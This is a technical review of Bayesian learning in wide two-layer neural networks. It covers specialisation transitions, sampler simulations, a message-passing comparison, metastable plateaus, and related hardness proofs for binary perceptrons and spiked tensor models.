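For the quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, the universal solution is rigorously known to be correct at every α. But for γ below about 1, the formula has its maximum at a positive overlap, which the rotation argument rules out. The free entropy at that maximum is within about 1 per cent of the correct value, and the function is so flat that numerical errors in ι could explain the wrong maximum. For γ above about 1, the formula gives the right answer, and setting Q = 0 always recovers the correct result. The flatness is still a weakness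 when locating α_sp, since a small error in f can move the transition a long way.

The formula also replaced a cruder approach from January, when Barbier and colleagues used a separate formula for each solution and located α_sp where the two free entropies cross. For the universal solution they treated S as a matrix built from Gaussian weights, as they do now. For the specialisation solution they treated the entries of S as independent Gaussian numbers, which reproduces the size of the entries but leaves out the correlations created by their shared weights. For ReLU with Gaussian weights, equal readouts, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, this gave a transition at α ≈ 5.54. They noted small deviations between theory and simulation near the transition, at α around 4, and hoped to correct them later.

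The unified formula appeared in May, and the October paper extended the approach to networks with more hidden layers. The formula keeps the correlations in S and agrees better with the simulations. When Q = 0, it reduces to the January formula for the universal solution, so only the specialisation solution changed. Among matrices with the same second moments, one with independent Gaussian entries is the hardest to guess, so the January formula should have overstated the difficulty of learning S in the specialised state, and therefore α_sp. The January version also used a single overlap for all neurons, whereas the unified formula lets Q depend on the readout, which produces the sequence of transitions from strong to weak neurons.

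## Simulations: the same sampler from two starting points

The theory gives two error curves for every network, one for the universal solution and one for the specialisation solution. Simulations test both curves by running the same sampler twice on the same data, once from an informed start and once from a random start. If the errors differ after long runs, at least one chain has not equilibrated. If they agree, both chains may have equilibrated, but only at that network size, since a chain that escapes a trap within the run at d = 150 may fail to do so at d = 300.

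Networks with 75 or 100 hidden neurons vary a lot from one random draw to the next. To reduce this variation, Barbier and colleagues set the readout values deterministically. With four possible values, they give each value to a quarter of the neurons, and for Gaussian readouts they use the quantiles of the distribution. Each point on the error curves discussed below is an average over 9 to 16 data sets, each with its own teacher.

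### Can an informed chain leave the teacher?

An informed start is useful only if the chain moves away from the teacher when the posterior favours other weights. Otherwise, the chain's low error would just reflect where it started.

In January, Barbier and colleagues checked this with HMC on a network with d = 200 and 20,000 Gaussian inner weights. The activation had linear, quadratic and cubic parts, the readouts were ±1 and the noise level was 1.25. They started the chain at the teacher's weights, where all overlaps equal 1. At α = 0.5, the neuron overlap fell to zero while the quadratic overlap settled at the universal solution's value. At α = 5, the neuron overlap stayed positive and settled at the value predicted for the specialisation solution.

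In a similar test in May, Barbier and colleagues used ReLU neurons, a noise level of 0.1 and about 125,000 HMC updates. At α = 1 with equal readouts, the cubic and higher overlaps decayed to zero. At α = 3 with Gaussian readouts, they stayed at their predicted positive values. The linear overlap remained close to 1 in both cases, as expected if the student always has access to the linear part of the teacher.

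HMC leaves the teacher when there is too little data to keep it there, so if an informed HMC chain stays close to the teacher for a long time, a stable or metastable state probably exists there. The same check is harder to pass with binary weights, for reasons that depend on the noise level.

### Binary weights

The Metropolis–Hastings runs use networks with d = 150 and γ = 0.5, which gives 11,250 inner weights of ±1, and all readouts equal 1. In January, Barbier and colleagues ran them at a noise level of 1.25 with three polynomial activations: the purely quadratic He₂/√2, the purely cubic He₃/√6, and the mixture He₂/√2 + He₃/6. They started the chains close to the teacher and averaged over 16 data sets.

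Where the specialisation solution exists, the errors of the informed chains follow its curve, including in a range just below α_sp where the solution is only metastable. At smaller α they drop back to the universal curve. Barbier and colleagues computed the error from the measured overlaps in January, and used half the Gibbs error when they presented the simulations again in October. Both versions agree closely with the theory.

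The cubic activation can be solved by hand and gives an idea of how far the chains have to move. The specialisation solution first appears at α ≈ 1.01 and becomes the equilibrium state at α ≈ 1.12, where the error drops from 1 to about 0.18. There, a typical posterior sample differs from the teacher in about 3 per cent of the weights, or about 370 of the 11,250. At α = 2, it differs in about 18 weights and the error is about 0.01. An informed chain therefore has only a short distance to move before it relaxes, while a random start differs from the teacher in about half the weights, or 5,600.

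When the readouts were discrete, either all equal to 1 or randomly ±1, chains started at random never found the specialisation solution, even at sample ratios where it dominates the posterior. There is therefore no escape time to measure. The evidence is less detailed than for Gaussian weights, because Barbier and colleagues state this result in the text, while their error curves for binary weights show the informed runs.

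The results are less clear for commonly used activations. With ReLU or ELU neurons at a noise level of 0.1, even the informed chains got stuck and did not equilibrate. Raising the noise keeps the sampler from getting stuck, but it also makes α_sp too large for the simulations to reach.

A rough count of information explains why they could not have both. Once the student knows the linear part of a ReLU teacher, the remaining output variance is about 0.09. At a noise level of 1.25, each example then carries at most ½ ln(1 + 0.09/1.25) ≈ 0.035 nats about the weights. Each binary weight contains 0.69 nats, so identifying the teacher takes about 20 examples per weight, or α ≈ 10. For d = 150 that is more than 220,000 examples, and the sampler has to check each flip against all of them. At a noise level of 0.1, the same count gives α ≈ 1. The true transition should be higher in both cases, because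 a student in the universal phase also learns part of the quadratic term.

At the lower noise level, flips near the teacher raise the energy too much to be accepted, as in the earlier estimate for α = 5. Even at α = 2, a flip raises the energy by about 40 ± 9. The sampler then acts much like a greedy search that accepts improvements and stops at the first setting that no single flip improves, which can be far from a typical posterior sample.

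Polynomial activations avoid this dilemma because the cubic or quadratic part makes up the whole output instead of a tenth or a quarter of it. The data then determine the weights at a noise level high enough for the chain to keep moving. The good match between theory and simulation for binary weights was found with these activations, and the specialisation curve for ReLU with binary weights is still largely untested.

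### GAMP-RIE, a polynomial-time comparison

A chain could get stuck because the data contain too little information, because the sampler is bad, or because no fast method exists. A different kind of algorithm helps to tell these explanations apart. Barbier and colleagues use GAMP-RIE (generalised approximate message passing with a rotational invariant estimator), which Maillard and colleagues developed in 2024 for purely quadratic networks.

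The extension to other activations relies on the argument that the cubic and higher terms act as extra noise before the student specialises. Barbier and colleagues describe the algorithm in five steps.

1. Estimate the constant part of the output by averaging all the labels.
2. Estimate the linear part, which is a list of d numbers, by Monte Carlo sampling. With n proportional to d², there are so many examples per unknown that the error vanishes as d grows.
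3. Subtract both parts from the labels and rescale the remainder. What is left is a noisy measurement of the quadratic matrix S, with a noise variance of Δ + g(1) instead of Δ, where g(1) is the variance of the cubic and higher terms.
4. Estimate S without sampling, by alternating two operations. Message passing combines the labels into a noisy version of the matrix. The denoiser then keeps the eigenvectors of this noisy version and corrects its eigenvalues, using the known distribution of the eigenvalues of S.
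5. Predict the label of a new input from the constant, the linear part and the estimated S.

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d. Its prediction is a quadratic function of the input, and it never estimates the weights of an individual neuron, so it cannot specialise. Like the universal solution, it does not use the prior on the weights and has an error of at least g(1).

In the simulations, the algorithm's error follows the universal curve at every α, before and after α_sp, apart from small deviations at low α that Barbier and colleagues attribute to the networks' finite size. They also show that the equations describing the algorithm for large d have the same solution as the equations for the universal solution. For binary weights, the algorithm's error stays on the universal curve even where the Metropolis–Hastings sampler enters a hard region and does worse.

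This comparison separates two kinds of failure. If a sampler's error is above the universal curve, a fast algorithm can do better with the same data. If its error is on the curve, the sampler does as well as the best known polynomial-time methods and misses only a solution that they also miss. The binary sampler can fail in both ways, but the HMC runs described below fail only in the second.

Barbier and colleagues doubt that the algorithm could beat the universal curve for binary weights if the denoiser in step 4 were replaced with one that uses the fact that the weights are ±1. Their earlier research on recovering a matrix from a noisy copy suggests that exploiting discrete entries is computationally hard. In October they conjectured that no polynomial-time method can achieve a lower error than the universal solution. If so, the problem has a statistical-to-computational gap, but the evidence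 for the gap is that the tested algorithms fail, and nobody has proved it for this model.

### Gaussian weights from both starts

With Gaussian weights, the comparison is more informative because HMC chains from both starts keep moving. In January, Barbier and colleagues used ReLU neurons with d = 150, γ = 0.5, a noise level of 0.1 and equal readouts, and averaged over 9 data sets. The informed chains ended on the specialisation curve. The chains with random starts ended on the universal curve, even above α ≈ 5.54, where the theory at that time placed the transition.

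The two sets of chains therefore disagree over a wide range of α, and the revised formula changes which set we consider to be at equilibrium. In October, Barbier and colleagues ran the same network at α = 5 and treated the state that informed chains reach as the equilibrium, so the revised theory places the transition below 5. For α between the new transition and 5.54, the January theory had labelled the wrong chains as equilibrated.

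In May, Barbier and colleagues extended the comparison to three readout distributions and a second activation, tanh(2x), again with d = 150 and a noise level of 0.1. They averaged over 10 data sets and tested each sample on 100,000 new inputs. The outcome depended on the network:

- For ReLU with equal readouts, the random starts again stayed on the universal curve, and the informed starts followed the specialisation curve.
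- For tanh(2x) with equal readouts, chains from both starts reached the specialisation curve.
- With four-valued or Gaussian readouts, the informed chains followed the specialisation curve for both activations. For tanh(2x), the random starts had a slightly higher error.

For the tanh network with equal readouts, the chains from the two starting points agree with each other and with the theory, so by this test sampling is easy. But this result is only for d = 150, and the theory suggests that sampling should be hardest when the readouts are equal. Runs at several values of d are needed to tell whether the chain crossed a low barrier or none at all.

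Barbier and colleagues repeated the informed runs on a larger scale in October, with d = 200 and 12 data sets per point. The errors again closely followed the specialisation curve for both activations and all three readout distributions, while those of GAMP-RIE followed the universal curve. With four-valued readouts, they also measured the overlaps of the strong and weak neurons separately in the tanh network. The strong neurons aligned at a smaller α than the weak ones, as predicted.

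### The plateau

The October paper also tracks the runs from random starts over time, at several values of d. Barbier and colleagues use two networks with γ = 0.5 and a noise level of 0.1, both at sample ratios where the specialisation solution has the lower error. One has ReLU neurons, four-valued readouts and α = 3. The other has tanh(2x) neurons, equal readouts and α = 2.5, so it belongs to the class that looked easy at d = 150. They plot half the Gibbs error after each HMC update, averaged over 10 data sets.

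Both networks behave the same way. The error first falls quickly, because the student can learn the linear part of the teacher, and for ReLU much of the quadratic part, without aligning any neurons. The descent then slows at the error of the universal solution. For small d this is only a bend in the curve, but for large d the error abruptly levels off and stays almost constant for a long time before slowly falling towards the error of the specialisation solution. The escape time grows with d, and Barbier and colleagues argue that the growth is exponential.

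The tanh network is the easiest to interpret. Its plateau lies at the universal solution's constant error of 0.103, where the student has learned only a linear function. Solving the formula for the specialisation solution gives an overlap of about 0.93 and an error of about 0.03, so escaping the plateau would reduce the error by more than two thirds. The data contain enough information for this improvement, but the time the chain needs to find it grows rapidly with d.

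The agreement between the plateau and the universal curve is strong evidence for the theory. Barbier and colleagues calculated the universal error from an equation for the posterior at equilibrium, without using HMC or its starting point. If the sampler had slowed down for an unrelated reason, such as a poor step size, there would be no reason to expect it to stop at this value for two different activations.

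Earlier runs showed the same effect in a quantity other than the error. In January, Barbier and colleagues used the activation He₂/√2 + He₃/6 with a noise level of 0.1 and α = 1, and tracked the overlap between the quadratic matrices of student and teacher. With equal readouts, the theory predicted an overlap of 0.883 for the universal solution and 0.941 for the specialisation solution, where 1 means full recovery. The overlap rose quickly, slowed near the lower value, and later settled at the higher one. Readouts of ±1 gave the same pattern. For Gaussian readouts, the final value was about 1 per cent off the prediction, and they could not tell whether the gap came from the finite network size or from something missing from the theory.

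Each curve is an average over 10 data sets, so the slow descent at the end does not show how a single chain escapes. The average would also fall gradually if each chain escaped suddenly but at a different time.

### Testing whether teacher and student are interchangeable

At equilibrium, the Nishimori identities let a posterior sample take the teacher's place in any average, so two independent students must disagree with each other exactly as much as each disagrees with the teacher. One can check this during a run.

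In October, Barbier and colleagues tested this with two independent HMC chains on the same data. Let λ¹ and λ² be the outputs of the two students on a test input and λ⁰ the teacher's output. At each step they computed

T = average of (λ¹ − λ²)² / average of (λ¹ − λ⁰)² − 1

over 50,000 test inputs. The network had d = 150, ReLU neurons, equal readouts, a noise level of 0.1 and α = 5. They ran the test twice, with both chains starting from random weights and with both starting from the teacher.

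The two students' errors on a test input are λ¹ − λ⁰ and λ² − λ⁰. If these errors have the same average size and their correlation is ρ, then T = 1 − 2ρ. The identity holds (T = 0) when ρ = 1/2. Half of a student's squared error is then common to all students, and the other half is specific to that student. Averaging over many students removes the specific half, so T = 0 is also the condition under which halving the Gibbs error is valid.

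Chains that have not relaxed generally fail the test. For example, two informed chains that have just left the teacher in independent directions have uncorrelated errors, so ρ = 0 and T = 1. In the experiment, T approached zero after enough steps for both informed and random starts. At α = 5 the informed chains are at equilibrium and the random ones are on the universal plateau, so the metastable state passes the test too.

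This result justifies the error measurements on the plateau. A chain there behaves as if it were sampling a smaller posterior in which only the universal solution exists. In terms of the network's outputs, the teacher looks like a typical member of this posterior. This is possible because two students on the plateau have no neuron overlap with each other, just as they have none with the teacher.

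It also means the test cannot detect metastability. Students drawn from the prior without any data would also pass, because the teacher and the two students would be three independent draws from the same distribution. The test can show that a chain has not relaxed, but not that it has found the best solution.

According to the theory, a student on the plateau also has the same training error as a specialised student. Every solution of the theory's equations satisfies the Nishimori identities by construction, and one of these identities implies that the average squared error of a posterior sample on the noisy training labels equals the teacher's, which is the noise level Δ. Practitioners who monitor training error, as many do, would see it settle at the correct value and could reasonably conclude that sampling had succeeded. On the test set, the two students' errors differ by a factor of three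 for the tanh network.

The published check covers one of the identities, at one sample ratio and one input dimension. The agreement between the plateau's height and the theory supports the other identities, as do the errors of predictions averaged over several plateau samples.

### Frozen chains and metastable chains

The word "glassy" covers both frozen and metastable chains. Barbier and colleagues apply it to the binary chains at low noise, which stop moving before they relax at all. The HMC chains on the plateau are also glassy, but they are in local equilibrium, and their only failure is that they do not leave the universal solution.

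| | Frozen chain | Metastable chain | Equilibrium chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | almost never change | change constantly | change constantly |
| Error over time | constant, at a value that depends on the start | fluctuates around the universal error | fluctuates around the optimal error |
| Does T reach zero? | not in general | yes | yes |
| Is half the Gibbs error valid? | no | yes, for the metastable solution | yes |
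| Example | binary weights, ReLU, noise 0.1 | Gaussian weights, ReLU, α = 5, random start | Gaussian weights, ReLU, α = 5, informed start |

The difference affects how one measures the error. For the frozen chains, Barbier and colleagues used a longer formula. For each order of the activation, it takes the teacher's overlap with itself, subtracts twice the teacher's overlap with a student, and adds the overlap between two students, then sums the results over all orders. The formula gives the true error of the sampler's average prediction, whatever distribution the sampler produces. That error has no particular relation to the optimal error, and none of the theory's curves describe it.

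In the extreme case where two informed chains never accepted a flip, all three overlaps would equal 1 and the formula would give an error of zero. A frozen informed chain can therefore appear to have an error below the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest any method can achieve from the data alone, because it started with information that the data do not contain.

The two conditions also have different causes. A binary sampler freezes because it can only make full flips, which raise the energy too much at low noise. HMC can avoid most rejections by taking smaller steps, but these do not help it leave the plateau, because aligned weights are rare. A chain can have both problems. At low noise, a binary chain that starts from random weights may freeze before it reaches the universal solution, which is consistent with the finding that GAMP-RIE does better than Metropolis–Hastings in the hard region.

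### A binary teacher and a Gaussian student

Another experiment helps separate the effect of the prior from that of the algorithm by changing only the teacher. Barbier and colleagues drew the teacher's inner weights from the binary distribution and sampled the student with HMC under a Gaussian prior. This prior does not match the teacher's weights, but it lets the student's weights vary continuously, as HMC requires.

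The chains descended rapidly, reached a plateau and escaped slowly, as they did with a Gaussian teacher. Barbier and colleagues conclude that the metastable state does not depend on the prior. The theory gives a reason to expect this, since the universal solution is the same for both priors and so doesn't depend on whether the student's prior is correct.

A sampler that moves continuously also gets stuck on binary teachers, so a difficulty specific to samplers restricted to weights of ±1 cannot explain why the binary runs failed. The experiment does not show whether a sampler that used the correct prior and could also move freely would escape sooner.

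The Nishimori identities are no longer guaranteed here, because the student's model does not match how the data were generated. The mismatch should have no effect on the plateau for large d, but it matters after the escape. A Gaussian prior does not restrict the weights to ±1, so even when the student's neurons line up with the teacher's, the student can only estimate each weight as a real number and should keep a larger error than a student with the binary prior.

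## Proofs and exact results in simpler models

The evidence for a barrier in the wide two-layer network comes from simulations and a theory with unproved steps. Some simpler models share features with this network, such as weights of ±1, a hidden teacher, or a signal that stays weak until the overlap is large. There are proofs that whole classes of algorithms fail in these models, although no single model has every feature of the wide network.

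### One neuron with a teacher

The binary perceptron is a single neuron with N weights of ±1 that outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. A teacher perceptron labels αN random inputs without noise, and a student looks for weights that reproduce every label. The number of examples per weight, α, corresponds to α/γ in the two-layer network.

Györgyi predicted in 1990 that the student's error jumps to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that exponentially many students fit the data below this value, while only the teacher fits it above.

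A short count shows where the jump comes from. A student with overlap q disagrees with the teacher on a random input with probability arccos(q)/π. The number of students with that overlap is about exp(N·H), where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + q)/2. The expected number of students that have overlap q and fit every label is therefore about exp(N·s), with

s(q) = H((1 + q)/2) + α ln(1 − arccos(q)/π)

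| Overlap q | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s at α = 1 | 0 | 0.157 | 0.131 | 0.044 | −0.004 | −0.015 |
| s at α = 1.5 | −0.347 | −0.046 | −0.015 | −0.034 | −0.044 | −0.038 |

At α = 1 there are exponentially many solutions at intermediate overlaps with the teacher. At α = 1.5 the exponent of the expected number of solutions is negative at every overlap below 1, so with high probability the teacher is the only solution. This first happens at α ≈ 1.448, which is therefore an upper bound on the transition. The true value is lower because rare data sets with very many solutions inflate the expected number.

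*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) obtains the same jump, at about 1.249, from a proved formula for the optimal error of one-layer models. It also compares this error with that of generalised approximate message passing (GAMP), the polynomial-time method on which GAMP-RIE builds. GAMP reaches the optimal error below 1.249 and above about 1.493. Between these values, the data determine the teacher, but GAMP stops at a poor solution.

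The poor solution disappears at the upper end of this range. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) identifies 1.49 as the spinodal, the point where a metastable state stops existing. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four heuristic algorithms that solve the problem except in nearly the same range, from about 1.0 to 1.5.

The jump does not require noiseless labels. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* derives the jump for a student trained at high noise, using only the overlap and the entropy, then extends the result to zero noise with the replica method.

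The perceptron has the same two competing solutions as the wide network, but its hard range is much narrower, and GAMP succeeds with about 20 per cent more data than the minimum. The sign function has a linear part, so the labels push the student towards the teacher from the start, and with enough data the student reaches it. In the cubic two-layer example, by contrast, the universal solution remained a local maximum of the free entropy at every α. The perceptron therefore supports the idea of a metastable state, but not of a barrier that persists however much data of order d² is available.

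Adding hidden neurons widens the gap. With two hidden neurons and binary weights, *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) places the jump to perfect generalisation at about 1.54 examples per input dimension. Message passing begins to specialise at about 1.58 and generalises perfectly only from about 1.99. *The committee machine* (2018) finds a large hard phase with many hidden neurons. In these models the number of neurons stays fixed as d grows, so each neuron has a finite share of the signal. It is an exact result that GAMP fails in the hard phase, but only a conjecture that every other polynomial-time algorithm fails there too.

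### Slow dynamics with random labels

Physicists have studied the binary perceptron even more closely in the storage problem, which has no teacher. The labels are random, and the question is how many the neuron can reproduce. Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that the limit is about 0.833 labels per weight, and mathematicians confirmed this only recently.

In papers from 1992 and 1993, Horner studied how long simulated annealing takes to reach this limit. In this method, a sampler starts at a high temperature, where it accepts many errors, and cools slowly. Horner's theory tracks the average product of each weight's values at two times. If the sampler explores freely, this correlation decays to a low value. Near a certain freezing temperature, it stays on a plateau before decaying, and below that temperature it never leaves the plateau in any finite number of sweeps over the data. *Bounds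 on learning in polynomial time* (Horner and Bethge, 1997) summarises these results.

For binary weights, Horner found a freezing temperature above zero at every α, even when the neuron has few labels to store. In simulations, cooling below this temperature brought little improvement, and some errors remained at every α. Runs with different N and running times indicated that annealing needs a time of order exp(N) to reach the full capacity.

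With continuous weights, the same neuron is easy to train. Horner and Bethge measured a median of about 5.5/(2 − α) passes through the data for a standard learning rule, which works up to that model's capacity of 2. The difficulty comes from restricting the weights to ±1, and it differs from the difficulty in the wide network, where samplers also reach a plateau with Gaussian weights.

Horner's theory is a calculation for infinitely large N, not a proof. It covers annealing and similar dynamics, and the extrapolation to exp(N) comes from simulations of small systems.

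### Isolated solutions

The shape of the solution set helps explain the freezing. In 2014, Huang and Kabashima computed how many solutions lie at a given distance from a typical one and found none closer than a distance proportional to N. A typical solution is therefore isolated, and moving to any other solution means changing a fixed fraction of the weights at once.

Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that for every positive α, there are positive constants c and δ such that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−c√N), all but a fraction exp(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN weight flips.

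A solution has no others close to it because the probability that a nearby setting of the weights is also a solution shrinks faster than the number of such settings grows. If a setting differs from the solution in m weights, their weighted sums differ by order √m, while the sums themselves spread over a range of order √N. A single example therefore distinguishes the two settings with probability of order √(m/N), and the chance that none of the αN examples does so is about exp(−c√(mN)). For m = 1 this is exp(−c√N), and a solution has only N such neighbours. For m = δN it is exp(−c√δ·N), while the number of settings at this distance grows like exp(δ ln(e/δ)·N). If δ is small, √δ is much larger than δ ln(e/δ), so there is no second solution at that distance.

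This count is rigorous for a teacher, and the table above gives examples. At α = 1 the exponent is negative for overlaps above about 0.965, so no other solution differs from the teacher in less than about 1.7 per cent of the weights. Because the teacher is a typical posterior sample, the same is true of a typical student. The storage problem has no teacher, and Gong and Li's main difficulty was extending the argument to it. The usual method requires tight bounds on how much the number of solutions varies between data sets, and no such bounds are available for the ordinary perceptron.

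They avoided this by drawing the number of examples from a Poisson distribution. The numbers of examples that rule out different sets of weights are then independent of each other. Adding an example can only remove solutions, so a classical correlation inequality separates the event that two neighbouring settings of the weights are both solutions from the total number of solutions.

The wide network does not freeze in this strict sense. A student that differs from a teacher perceptron in one weight gets about 0.64·α√N labels wrong, which grows without limit as N increases. In the two-layer regression model, flipping one weight raises the energy by about 2(α/γ)/Δ times the average squared slope of the activation, regardless of d. For the earlier ReLU example at a noise level of 1.25, the rise is about 8 at d = 150 and would be the same at d = 1,500. Binary chains at low noise do freeze in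 practice, but the theorem on isolated solutions does not explain the metastable plateau.

### Why finding a solution can be easier than sampling one

Several algorithms solve the storage problem quickly at moderate α, even though isolated solutions would seem to make learning hopeless. Kim and Roche proved in 1998 that a simple majority-vote procedure works up to α = 0.005, and a recent algorithm by Li, Schramm and Zhou extends the guarantee to 0.1. Message-passing heuristics also find solutions in simulations.

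Baldassi and co-authors proposed in 2015 that some algorithms succeed because they end up in rare regions where solutions lie densely together, away from the isolated solutions. Abbe, Li and Sly later proved part of this. At small α, there is a cluster of solutions that stretches across almost the whole space of weights, and one can cross it by flipping one weight at a time without ever leaving the solutions. A version of the majority-vote algorithm finds solutions inside this cluster. Gong and Li's theorem implies that all such clusters together contain at most a fraction exp(−c√N) of the solutions.

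An algorithm can fit the training data perfectly and still fail to sample from the posterior. A search algorithm can succeed by finding only solutions in the dense regions, but a sampler must return each solution with its correct probability. Since nearly all solutions are isolated, a correct sampler must almost always return an isolated one.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that a large class of algorithms cannot reliably find the isolated solutions. These algorithms are stable, meaning that a tiny random change in the data moves their output by much less than √N, the scale of the distances between weight settings. The class includes the Kim–Roche algorithm and all polynomials in the data of degree well below N/log N.

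1. Suppose a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability s. Change the data slightly and run it again. Its output hardly moves.
2. With probability about s, a small ball around the first output then contains a solution of the changed data and, because that solution is isolated, no other.
3. Divide the ball into two parts so that the probabilities that each part contains a solution have a product of at least 2s²/9.
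4. Two weight settings in the same small ball are similar, so if one satisfies all the constraints, the other becomes more likely to do so. Both parts therefore contain a solution with probability at least 2s²/9.

This last event means that the ball contains two solutions, which has probability at most about 1 − s. Hence 2s²/9 ≤ 1 − s, so s is at most about 0.842. This bound is weak, since a success rate of 84 per cent would still be useful. A second, more informative theorem shows that a stable algorithm that finds some solution with probability near 1 finds an isolated one with probability near 0.

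An earlier and stronger result on sampling concerns a related model, the symmetric binary perceptron. In this model every weighted sum must lie between −κ√N and κ√N, and this symmetry makes the number of solutions much easier to control. *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (El Alaoui and Gamarnik, 2024) proves that no stable algorithm can sample the solutions even approximately, at any α for which solutions exist. A tiny change in the data replaces nearly all solutions with others that differ in a fixed fraction of the weights. A stable algorithm's output hardly changes, so its distribution cannot be close to the correct one both before and after the change. The impossibility result also holds for Boolean circuits of small depth and size.

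These theorems do not settle whether Markov chains can sample efficiently, because a chain that runs for a very long time is not automatically stable. Small differences can accumulate from step to step. El Alaoui and Gamarnik point out that a chain that moves only between solutions, one flip at a time, fails anyway because the solutions are not connected. Simulated annealing can pass through settings that violate constraints, so this argument does not rule it out. They believe that it needs exponential time but leave this open.

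Some other proofs of hardness use the overlap gap property. In its simplest form, any two solutions are either close together or far apart, even if they solve two related data sets. As one data set gradually changes into an independent one, the output of a stable algorithm moves in small steps from its first position to a distant one, so at some point it would have to be at an intermediate distance, which the property rules out. Stronger versions use groups of several solutions.

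For the symmetric perceptron with small κ, this argument gives a hardness limit that nearly matches what efficient algorithms achieve. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) rules out stable algorithms when α exceeds a constant times κ² log(1/κ), while efficient algorithms work up to a constant times κ². At κ = 0.1, solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.27, far above κ² = 0.01. Even finding a single solution is therefore hard for stable algorithms over most of the range where solutions exist.

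An overlap gap does not by itself prove that a problem is hard. Gong and colleagues mention easy optimisation problems that have one, and a related counterexample for sampling. Calculations in *Sampling Through Algorithmic Diffusion in Non-Convex Perceptron Problems* (Straziota, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) indicate that diffusion-based samplers, which turn noise into a solution step by step, also fail on the ordinary binary perceptron at every α.

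In the wide network, as in the perceptron, the easily reached solutions differ from the typical ones. But the wide network's easily reached state, the universal solution, is a huge set of weight settings, while the perceptron's easy solutions are exponentially rare.

### Barriers with continuous weights

None of the perceptron results apply to Gaussian weights, which a sampler can change by small amounts. The relevant proofs for Gaussian weights concern entropic barriers, which arise because the weights a sampler must find are rare.

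The clearest example is the spiked tensor model. A hidden unit vector with n entries generates a three-dimensional array whose entries are products of three of its components. The data are this array plus Gaussian noise, and the parameter λ sets the strength of the signal. *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors* illustrates the barrier with an averaged version in which the log-likelihood at overlap q is nλq³/2. Adding the logarithm of the share of directions that have this overlap gives, per dimension,

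λq³/2 + ½ ln(1 − q²)

At λ = 2.1 this function starts at 0 for q = 0, falls to −0.020 at q ≈ 0.37, and rises to a maximum of +0.030 at q ≈ 0.77. Almost all the posterior probability is therefore near q = 0.77. Moving towards the hidden vector always improves the fit, but a chain that starts near q = 0 still has to cross the dip. This takes on the order of exp(0.020n) steps, or about 27,000 at n = 500 and about 750 million at n = 1,000.

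For the actual model with noise, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved that samplers with small steps need exponential time to leave the starting region when λ is below about n^(1/4). Researchers conjecture that every polynomial-time algorithm fails below the same scale. Local methods, including gradient descent, message passing and common samplers, probably need λ of order n^(1/2), but it is still unknown whether samplers that use the correct posterior can succeed between the two scales.

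Comparing gains in log-likelihood places the wide network on this scale. A single cubic neuron contributes exactly such an array to the network's output, and aligning it raises the log-likelihood by order nq³/k, where n is now the number of examples. In the tensor model, the gain is of order dλ²q³ for a vector with d entries. Setting the two gains equal with n = αd² gives λ² of order αd/k.

| Width of the network | Signal strength λ per neuron | Comparison with the tensor model |
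|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | order d^(1/2) | at the scale where local methods start to work |
| k of order √d | order d^(1/4) | at the scale where the best known methods start to work |
| k = γd | order 1 | below both, in the range where local samplers provably fail |

This translation treats the other neurons as noise and ignores help from the quadratic part of the activation, so it is a plausibility argument, not a theorem about networks. It suggests why width matters, since with d² examples a narrow network could be learnable while one with k = γd might not be. At d = 150, d^(1/4) is only about 3.5, so small simulations cannot separate these scales well.

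In *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors*, Bandeira, Maillard, Nickl and Wang also prove a result for regression, the kind of task the network performs. They consider N noisy examples and D parameters with a Gaussian prior, and let D and N grow in proportion, as in the interpolation regime. They construct a regression function that has three properties at once.

- The posterior probability concentrates in a small ball around the true parameters.
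- Outside an arbitrarily small ball around the truth, the posterior density increases steadily as one moves towards it.
- A sampler with small steps can still need at least exp(cN) steps to reach the ball.

The theorem covers any Markov chain that leaves the posterior unchanged and almost never makes a large jump. This includes two common methods that propose a small move and then accept or reject it. The preconditioned Crank–Nicolson algorithm shrinks the current parameters slightly and adds a small random draw from the prior, while the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm takes a small gradient step and adds noise. The theorem covers Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only if a whole trajectory is too short to jump over the barrier.

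The theorem guarantees that a bad starting point exists, not that most starting points are bad, though for the Crank–Nicolson algorithm the bad point lies in a thin shell just outside radius 1, the typical length of a draw from the prior. A larger limitation is that the regression function was built to produce the barrier. It depends only on the length of the parameter vector and has no neurons. The result shows that running times can be exponential even with a Gaussian prior and a single-peaked posterior, but it does not show that a neural network has such a posterior.

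### Why Langevin dynamics can fail where message passing succeeds

Comparing samplers with message passing helps to separate problems that are hard for every known method from those that are hard only for samplers. Langevin dynamics, the continuous-time process behind the gradient-based samplers above, moves the weights along the gradient of the log-posterior and adds random noise.

Many inference problems have three noise thresholds. Below the highest, the data suffice for a good estimate, and below the second, message passing finds it. Ghio, Dandi and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks*, report that existing theory predicts a third, lower threshold, below which Langevin dynamics and Monte Carlo samplers also succeed. Between the second and third thresholds, these samplers can get stuck on a problem that message passing solves in a few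 iterations.

The two methods behave differently because message passing stores a mean and a variance for each weight, while a Langevin chain always occupies a single setting of the weights. The means start near zero, which represents an average over an enormous number of settings, and the updates can shift this average gradually towards the signal. If the poor region is split into many separate valleys that reflect the noise in the data, the Langevin chain falls into one of them and no longer responds to the weak pull of the signal.

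Antenucci and co-authors found such valleys in 2019, in the problem of recovering a low-rank matrix from noisy entries. They calculated that the hard phase has exponentially many metastable states, some of which persist at noise levels where message passing already works. In 2020, Sarao Mannelli and co-authors solved the equations of Langevin dynamics for a model that combines a noisy matrix with a noisy tensor. They found that the dynamics needed a stronger signal than message passing did, and attributed the difference to leftover glassiness. Both calculations are exact for large systems, but the models have one hidden vector rather than a layer of neurons.

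In the two-layer simulations, only the binary sampler fits this pattern. HMC with Gaussian weights matched the error of GAMP-RIE, so sampling added no further error.

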